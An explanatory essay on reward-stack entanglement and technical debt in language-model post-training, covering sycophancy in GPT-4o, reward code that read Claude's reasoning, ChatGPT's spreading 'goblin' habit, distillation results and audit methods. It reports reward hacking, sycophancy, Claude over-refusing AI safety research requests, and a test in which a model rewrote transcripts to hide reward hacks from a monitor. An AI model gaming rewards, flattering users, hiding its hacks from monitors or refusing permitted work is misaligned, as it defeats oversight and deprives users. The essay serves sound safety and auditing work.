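The table rates each of them, along with divided ownership, against five cases. "Strong" means the published facts support the explanation, "partial" means it covers only part of what happened, and "possible" means it fits but has no direct evidence.

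| Case | Divided ownership | Unpredictable training | Missing check | Spreading habit | Overruled warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Possible | Partial | Strong | Unknown | Disputed |
| Reward code that read Claude's reasoning | Possible | No | Strong | No | No sign |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Possible | Partial | Partial | Strong | No sign |
| Word limit in Claude Code | Possible | No | Strong | No | No sign |
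| Verma's search agent | No | Partial | No | No | No |

*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) studied seven projects and found that developers struggled to estimate a system's results before training and testing it. One project, which aimed to detect automated players in online poker, had promising early results, but the company cancelled it because nobody could predict how well the finished product would work. The team consisted of two or three consultants and one or two internal experts, so its size is unlikely to have caused the unpredictability.

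But unpredictability explains surprises during training better than it explains faulty releases. By the time a company decides whether to release a model, training is over and the model is available for testing, as GPT-4o was.

A missing check therefore explains more of the releases than anything else, but this explanation is easy to overuse, because after any incident someone can name a test that would have caught it. The explanation is convincing only if people had reason to think of the test beforehand. In the GPT-4o case they did, because staff were already discussing the model's sycophancy. Anthropic also had reason to check what its reward code could read, because it had found a smaller exposure of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had much less reason to count mentions of goblins before anyone had noticed them, so the table rates the missing check as only partial in that case.

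The goblins are better explained by a habit that spread. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the model started mentioning the creatures elsewhere. A habit can spread this way with only one faulty component and one set of parameters, so the component's owner would have been surprised even if the system had no other rewards. Raj and colleagues saw something similar when their model carried the habit of making one tool call at a time into tasks that needed several at once. Divided ownership could have contributed to the goblins at a later stage, if the people who designed the reward didn't know that its rollouts would become training data.

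If a warning was overruled, at least some people foresaw the problem. The two accounts of the GPT-4o update disagree about whether staff flagged sycophancy before the release, but agree that some testers had misgivings and that OpenAI went ahead. According to Conway's paper, a manager who hires an established contractor is safe from blame if the project fails, because people will conclude that the task was hard. Favourable user data may similarly protect a manager who overrules a warning, since a decision based on measurements is easier to defend than one based on a few colleagues' unease. There is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI.

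OpenAI's launch process may have lacked a sycophancy test because no team was responsible for sycophancy, which would make divided ownership the deeper cause. But a single person in charge of every reward, with the same tests and deadline, would have seen the same good results for the GPT-4o update and would have had to choose between them and the testers' doubts. That person might have thought of adding the missing test, but owning all the rewards would not have made the need for it much more obvious.

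### When one person owns every reward

Verma's experiment comes close to this imaginary case. One person chose all five components and their weights, so the knowledge was in one place, but the rewards still failed in combination. Verma found the decline in accuracy by testing on held-out questions.

The fault could also have been found by calculation. Setting F1 to zero in the weighted sum leaves the grounding reward minus the penalties, which shows that the agent could earn points for a wrong answer, although only a trial run could show how often it would. One person can therefore know all the relevant facts and still not connect them. Five components form ten pairs, and nothing prompts their owner to check each one.

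The case also counts against the prediction drawn from Conway's law. Verma had nobody to negotiate with but still began with a weighted sum, perhaps because it is the simplest way to combine several scores. So a large company's use of a weighted sum is only weak evidence that its teams don't communicate.

Sculley and colleagues' 2015 paper describes two ways an input signal can change while a model depends on it. Different engineers may own the signal and the model, or the signal may come from a second model that updates over time. The second can happen even if one person owns both the signal and the model that uses it. In this account, separate ownership makes a technical dependency more dangerous, but the dependency exists without it.

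One small project can show that rewards can fail in combination without divided ownership, but not that divided ownership does no harm. Having one owner may have made the repair easier, because Verma could simply put four components behind a gate that depended on the fifth. If five people at a company had each owned one component, all five would have had to agree to the same repair, and four would have had to accept that their component would sometimes count for nothing. Divided ownership may therefore affect how long a fault lasts more than whether anyone foresees it.

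### Whether the debt can be repaid

If a single careful owner can't avoid these failures, they may be a permanent feature of machine learning rather than a debt. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to the word "debt" for this reason, and traces the problems that Sculley and colleagues described to conditions that tidying can't remove. Feedback loops arise because a model changes the system it describes. For example, when a prosecutor's office uses a model to rank its cases, the ranking affects which witnesses the office interviews, and so changes how strong the cases become. Dependence on data arises because every model belongs to a particular organisation at a particular time.

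The paper restricts its claims to models that support decisions in institutions such as courts and health services, and it doesn't discuss entanglement by name. But the objection applies to entanglement at least as well. A language model computes all its answers from one set of parameters, so a reward for one behaviour can always affect others. Sculley and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that mixing signals makes it impossible to isolate improvements.

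A debt can be worth managing even if nobody can ever clear it. Sculley and colleagues write that "all debt needs to be serviced", which is a weaker requirement than repaying it in full. Many governments and companies carry debt indefinitely, and its size and interest still matter to them. A reward stack with ten components has 45 pairs that might interact. Removing three components leaves 21 pairs, less than half as many. A team can also clear some individual debts completely, for example by deleting a length penalty that no longer has a bias to correct, or by finding out who uses a reward model's scores.

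The objectors' own standard supports this reply. They argue that a model only has to be better than what the organisation does now, not perfect. A team can likewise judge its reward stack by whether it is easier to maintain than last year's, without imagining one that needs no maintenance.

The metaphor has another weakness, which matters more when ownership is divided. The person who benefits from a loan normally also repays it. But when one team adds a reward component, it gets the improvement it wanted, while the extra work falls on everyone whose components now behave differently. Economists call this an externality, and the standard example is pollution. Cunningham's small team did the extra work its own debt created, so it had a good reason to keep that debt low. A team that can leave most of the work to others has much less reason to do so, even if it fully foresees the work.

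## Engineering remedies and how far they carry over

Sculley and colleagues propose remedies for most of the problems they describe. They had prediction systems in mind, but each remedy has a counterpart in a reward stack. In the table, a known problem is one that somebody already suspects or has a test for.

| Remedy from 2015 | In a reward stack | Main cost | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
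| Isolate models and combine them | Train specialists on separate rewards, then combine them | Training every specialist | Nothing by itself, but it limits how far a change spreads |
| Leave out one feature at a time | Retrain without one component | A training run per component | Known problems, and unknown ones if the evaluation is broad |
| Keep a fixed version of a signal | Freeze a reward model | Scores that go out of date | Known problems, by comparing versions |
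| Restrict access and record dependencies | Limit what each component can read, and label datasets with the rewards behind them | Keeping the records accurate | Known kinds of forbidden or forgotten links |
| Compare configurations | Compare weights, versions and combining code between runs | Very little | Unintended edits |
| Monitor slices of the data | Break results down by product, language or user setting | False alarms | Unknown causes of known behaviours |

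### Training specialists separately

Where a problem splits naturally into parts, Sculley and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each part. Several AI companies now do this in post-training. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes training separate experts for science and mathematics, code, and agentic tasks, merging them, and finishing with general reinforcement learning. Instead of merging, many reports from 2026 describe distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the specialists, called its teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student with more than ten teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve.

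In this kind of distillation, the student writes a rollout and the training program sends it to the teacher for that type of task. The program then compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token. In a common version, the token's advantage is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 3 ≈ 1.1, so the update makes the token more likely. The original rewards are often not used at this stage. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes switching off the graders while seven specialists teach one student.

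Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained experts in mathematics, science, code, instruction following and tool use, starting from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the main options under the same conditions: merging the experts' parameters, distilling the experts into a student, and training one model jointly on all five domains.

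| | Average, 4B | Instruction following (IFBench), 4B | Average, 8B | Mathematics (AIME 2025), 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 19.0 |
| Separate experts | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 39.2 |
| Merged parameters | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 37.1 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 45.7 |

Merging and distillation have similar averages but distribute the gains differently. Merging summed the experts' parameter changes, scaled to 60%, and kept 57% of the 4B expert's gain in instruction following, which the other experts' changes did not improve. The science and code experts' changes did improve mathematics, where the merged model outperformed the mathematics expert. Distillation kept 91% of the gain in instruction following, but on average the student did not surpass its teachers.

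Other results differ on how much distillation helps. *MOPD* (2026), which proposes one version, reports that it closed 91–95% of the gap between student and teachers in every domain and clearly beat joint training and merging. But *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that simply sending each prompt to the teacher for its domain never beat the best student trained by a single teacher.

Isolation takes more compute at first but may save compute later. For the 4B model, training five experts and distilling them took 5,960 GPU-hours, compared with 3,042 for joint training. If one domain's reward changes, a team can retrain that expert (1,044 hours on average) and repeat the distillation (741 hours), which takes 1,785 hours in total, compared with 3,042 for repeating the joint run. On these figures, isolation uses less compute overall from the third change onward.

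### Where entanglement returns

Teams usually divide specialist models by task, so many rewards stay entangled inside each one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two specialists that a team can train and evaluate independently, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The rewards for helpfulness, safety and conversation often score the same answer, so this division would not have separated the rewards that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

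The specialists can also fail to combine. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA developed the student and its teachers in parallel, and many of the teachers had their own supervised training data. Distilling them directly worked poorly. NVIDIA's explanation is that the student's rollouts looked unfamiliar to the teachers, whose token probabilities were then a poor guide. A brief round of supervised training on the teachers' data helped a lot in two of three tests:

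| Test | Student before | Distilled directly | Distilled after brief training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (GDPval) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Working in parallel is one of the main reasons to use specialists, but here it caused the mismatch. *MOPD* likewise found that stable training depended on teachers that shared the student's origin.

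Distillation can also erode abilities that no specialist covers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a frozen copy of the student acts as the teacher for those tasks. The copy gives no signal while the student still matches it and pulls the student back when it drifts. Developers also still have to choose weights, in the form of each teacher's share. In the second stage of that training, the alignment teacher had a 30% share, three vision and video teachers had 20% each, and the frozen copy had 10%.

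Wu and colleagues' results also weaken an argument for merging. Earlier researchers took nearly perpendicular parameter changes as a sign that specialists would not interfere with one another. In the layer that Wu and colleagues examined most closely, the changes for instruction following and tool use were almost exactly perpendicular, yet training the 4B model on instruction following lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points.

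A reward stack poses a harder problem because its components often score the same answer, so no program can send that answer to just one teacher. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by training a separate teacher to favour each reward and distilling a mixture of the teachers into one student.

The earlier example with four possible answers shows the weakness of imitating such a mixture. One single-reward policy always gave answer 1 and the other always gave answer 2. A student that imitates both equally will give answer 1 half the time and answer 2 half the time, for an average reward of 0. It will never give answer 4, which earns ½, because neither teacher gives it.

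Wang and colleagues avoided this by also training the student on the equally weighted sum of the original rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter model and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two specialist teachers scored 5.500 and 5.522 overall. Distillation alone reached 5.544, and adding the summed reward raised the score to 5.639. The best result therefore used the same summed reward that the specialists were meant to replace. The reward models that trained the student also produced these scores, so some of the gain may reflect those models' biases.

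### Leaving out one component

Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly retraining a model, leaving out one feature at a time, to find features that contribute little. These accumulate when a newer feature makes an old one redundant, or when a team under deadline pressure adds a group of features because the group helps as a whole. Reward components can accumulate in the same way. For example, a length penalty may remain after the bias it corrected is gone.

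With ten components, the test takes eleven training runs, or several times as many if the team repeats each run to average out random variation. Small models and short runs take less compute, but both can mislead. Sculley and colleagues warn that "results found at small scale rarely reflect the reality at full scale".

Wang and colleagues' tool-calling experiments give an example. They varied the weights on accuracy and format, and measured how many answers had the required format:

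| Weights (accuracy, format) | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 8.8% | 97.5% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 97.5% | 97.2% |

The reward weights made a large difference at 1.5 billion parameters but hardly mattered in a model twice the size. A team that tested only the smaller model would conclude that format needs most of the weight. The test set had only 80 prompts, but the differences in the smaller model are far too large to be chance variation in the prompts.

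Short runs have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues' joint training was behind at step 300 but caught up later, so a comparison then would have underrated it. With Verma's first five-part reward, accuracy on held-out questions fell between steps 500 and 1,000, so a run stopped at step 500 would have overrated that reward.

Merging could provide a test that takes less compute. A team with five experts can build a merged model for each of the 32 possible combinations in minutes and needs further compute only for evaluation. Wu and colleagues found that merged and jointly trained models gained and lost in similar places, so the merged models might roughly predict what joint training would do. On the 2025 AIME, the merged model beat the 8B mathematics expert by 2.2 points, while the jointly trained model beat it by 6.5.

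Testing components by removing one at a time can also make two useful components look unnecessary. Suppose an unwanted behaviour has log-odds of +1 (73%) without any safeguard, and each of two components lowers the log-odds by 5. With both, the behaviour occurs in about 0.01% of answers. Removing either one raises the rate to only 1.8%. A team that dropped both because of these tests would bring the rate back to 73%. The safe procedure is to remove one component, adopt the new stack, and then retest the rest.

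These runs can reveal effects nobody suspected, such as a format reward that also keeps answers in the user's language, but only if the team evaluates the retrained model broadly or reads its answers.

### Freezing a reward model

A frozen reward model protects other teams from unannounced changes. But Sculley and colleagues note that fixed versions go stale and that somebody has to maintain several at once.

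Staleness is worse for frozen rewards than for frozen signals such as a table that assigns words to topics. The table goes out of date as language changes, but a reward model also goes out of date as the policy learns to exploit it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it is smaller or less capable than the policy. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA trained a new reward model based on Ultra.

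The new reward model can also score answers against written principles, so NVIDIA can change what the model rewards without retraining it. Editing a principle can change the scores as much as retraining would, so freezing the model's parameters is no longer enough to keep the reward fixed. A team also needs to record which version of the principles each run used.

Before switching reward model versions, a team can score the same stored rollouts with both and compare the results, which requires no training. In the length-penalty example, the biased reward model scored the thorough answer 3.0 points higher than the other answer, and the corrected one scored it 1.0 point higher. Sorting the differences by length would have made the change obvious to the owner of the penalty. But Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on fixed answers can't show what a policy will learn, so people can use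 the comparison to see that they need to check their component, but not to predict what they will find.

Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from held-out data instead of setting them by hand. A filter that accepts the top 16% of a standard set of answers keeps working when a new reward model scores everything half a point lower, unlike the filter with a fixed threshold in the earlier example.

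### Recording what depends on what

The simplest access restriction is to pass each reward component only the parts of a rollout that it needs. For example, a unit test gets only the program and a language classifier gets only the final answer, so neither can score the written reasoning.

Distillation complicates this rule because the teacher normally scores every token the student writes, including its reasoning. If the teacher has learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, the student will tend to learn to do the same, even though no reward component has scored the student's reasoning.

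Sculley and colleagues also describe a tool at Google that let engineers label data sources and features, so that a program could check the labels and trace every dependency. A reward stack would need two similar records. One would list the fields each component reads. The other would list the model that generated each dataset, the rewards that scored it and the filters that selected it.

With the second record, OpenAI could have found every example in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data that came from rollouts the Nerdy reward had scored. OpenAI instead searched the data for creature words, which can find only the tics on the word list. A search using the record would have missed some examples too, because the habit had spread to rollouts that the Nerdy reward never scored. The two searches would have worked best together.

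*DeepSeek-V4* offers some evidence that detailed records are practical at scale. DeepSeek's platform runs hundreds of thousands of concurrent sandboxes (isolated environments where models can execute commands) and logs each command and its result in order. Engineers can trace every change to its origin and replay a session exactly. Tracing which reward influenced an answer is harder because every reward in a run changes the same parameters.

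Configuration records take less work. Sculley and colleagues recommend writing each configuration as a small change from the last one, making differences easy to see, and detecting unused settings automatically. Verma kept a manifest for each run so that people could compare runs. But a list of edits can understate their effects. In the earlier GRPO example, adding a component with a standard deviation of 1 would appear as one new line, although it cut the correlation between correctness and the advantage from 1 to 0.45. A team could also log and compare those correlations.

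### Monitoring slices

Averages can hide large changes in a small part of the data. If a behaviour becomes 10 percentage points more common in an optional personality that produces 2.5% of responses, the overall rate rises by only 0.25 points. The average scores of Wu and colleagues' methods differed by at most 1.4 points, but their scores on one benchmark differed by 8.6.

Breaking results down by slice helped OpenAI trace the goblins to the Nerdy personality. This method works less well when no particular behaviour is suspected, because there are many more comparisons to make. A company that tracks 100 behaviours in 50 slices makes 5,000 comparisons, and testing each at a 5% significance level would produce about 250 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

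Two of the paper's other monitoring suggestions carry over. One is to check predictions against what happens. If a reward model predicts that people will prefer the new policy's answers 70% of the time, but they prefer them only 50% of the time, the policy has probably learned to exploit the reward model. The other is to raise an alarm when a system takes an action unusually often. Verma's agent had almost stopped searching, so the useful alarm there would have been for an action that had become too rare.

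### Altering one part of a rollout

Redwood Research proposes a test for whether reward code responds to written reasoning:

1. Take a random sample of rollouts.
2. Change the reasoning in each one and leave everything else alone.
3. Score the original and the altered version with the same reward code.
4. Check whether the scores differ by more than they do when the code scores the same rollout twice.

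The last step matters when the grader is a language model, because its scores vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the average difference over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.014, so a consistent shift of 0.05 would stand out.

The result depends on how the auditor edits the reasoning. A grader that penalises only admitted shortcuts would give a paraphrase of harmless reasoning the same score as the original, so the auditor should also try adding a sentence that admits a shortcut. An edit can also raise some scores and lower others, leaving the average unchanged, so the auditor should check the individual differences too.

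Random samples will usually miss a very rare fault. But if the fault belongs to a particular environment (a training task with its reward code), testing a few rollouts from every environment would find it, even if training rarely used that environment. Redwood also suggests concentrating some audits on the end of training, because that stage may have more influence on the finished model. It estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

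The same test works for other features. An auditor could translate an answer, lengthen it or insert praise for the user, and see which reward components change. Someone has to choose the feature for each test, so the method is best for confirming or ruling out a suspicion.

### Comparing rollouts with and without a feature

OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward compared the scores of unedited rollouts that mentioned the creatures with the scores of those that didn't, on each task.

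Comparing answers to the same task avoids the common error of mistaking a difference between tasks for an effect of what the answers contain. Suppose a reward gives every story 0.8 and every piece of tax advice 0.4, whether or not it mentions goblins. If goblins appear in 50 of 100 stories and 1 of 100 tax answers, answers with goblins average 0.79 and those without average 0.53. The reward appears to favour goblins strongly in these averages, although the difference within each task is zero.

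Even when an auditor compares answers within a task, those containing "goblin" may score higher because they are more playful, rather than because of the word itself. The auditor can check by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again. But the first comparison is more useful for predicting what training will do, because training tends to make a feature more common whenever it accompanies higher total scores, whether or not the reward responds to the feature itself.

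A team could also find unknown problems by running this audit in reverse, starting from a reward rather than from goblins and checking which words are unusually common in the rollouts it scores highly. With 10,000 words and ten reward components, this takes 100,000 comparisons, and a 5% significance level would flag about 5,000 of them by chance. A threshold of one in a million would flag about 0.1 by chance, and a large training run has enough rollouts to meet it. Word counts would probably have found the goblins, but they would be less likely to find flattery, which can take many forms. People or a language model would therefore also have to read the high-scoring answers and describe what they have in common.

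### What Anthropic's checks missed

Anthropic combines several checks of this kind. In its main review of training environments, it looks for exploitable or mismatched rewards. It also ran a separate check for environments that might encourage a model to seek power. None scored highly on that check, and people who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning.

The main review missed some faults, and Anthropic has not measured what share it catches. Planting faults is one way to measure this. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults, they catch about 80%, so if they have also found 200 real faults, about 50 more probably remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for kinds that nobody has thought of.

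Anthropic similarly tested its training monitor on known reward hacks. It then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor reliably caught, to hide the hacks. The model never avoided a severe rating with a single attempt, but it hid about 40% of the hacks when it had up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train models against the monitor.

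To keep its checks informative, Anthropic separates them as researchers separate training data from test data. Its broadest monitoring and audits serve as the final test. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a small fixed evaluation that reproduces it. The company then develops a fix using training data that differs from both the evaluation and the final test, and uses the evaluation to check whether the fix works.

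This approach has repaired at least one fault that resembles entanglement. Claude was refusing too many requests about AI safety research. Anthropic found that the model had learned to refuse prompts written in certain styles because of an imbalance between existing datasets on the safety of AI agents. After showing that the style itself changed the refusal rate, Anthropic corrected the balance without training on any AI safety research requests. The investigation began with a visible symptom, and reviewing the datasets one at a time would probably not have revealed the imbalance.

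In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. A more capable model can exploit faults that earlier models did not, so an environment that passed review for one model may need another review for the next.
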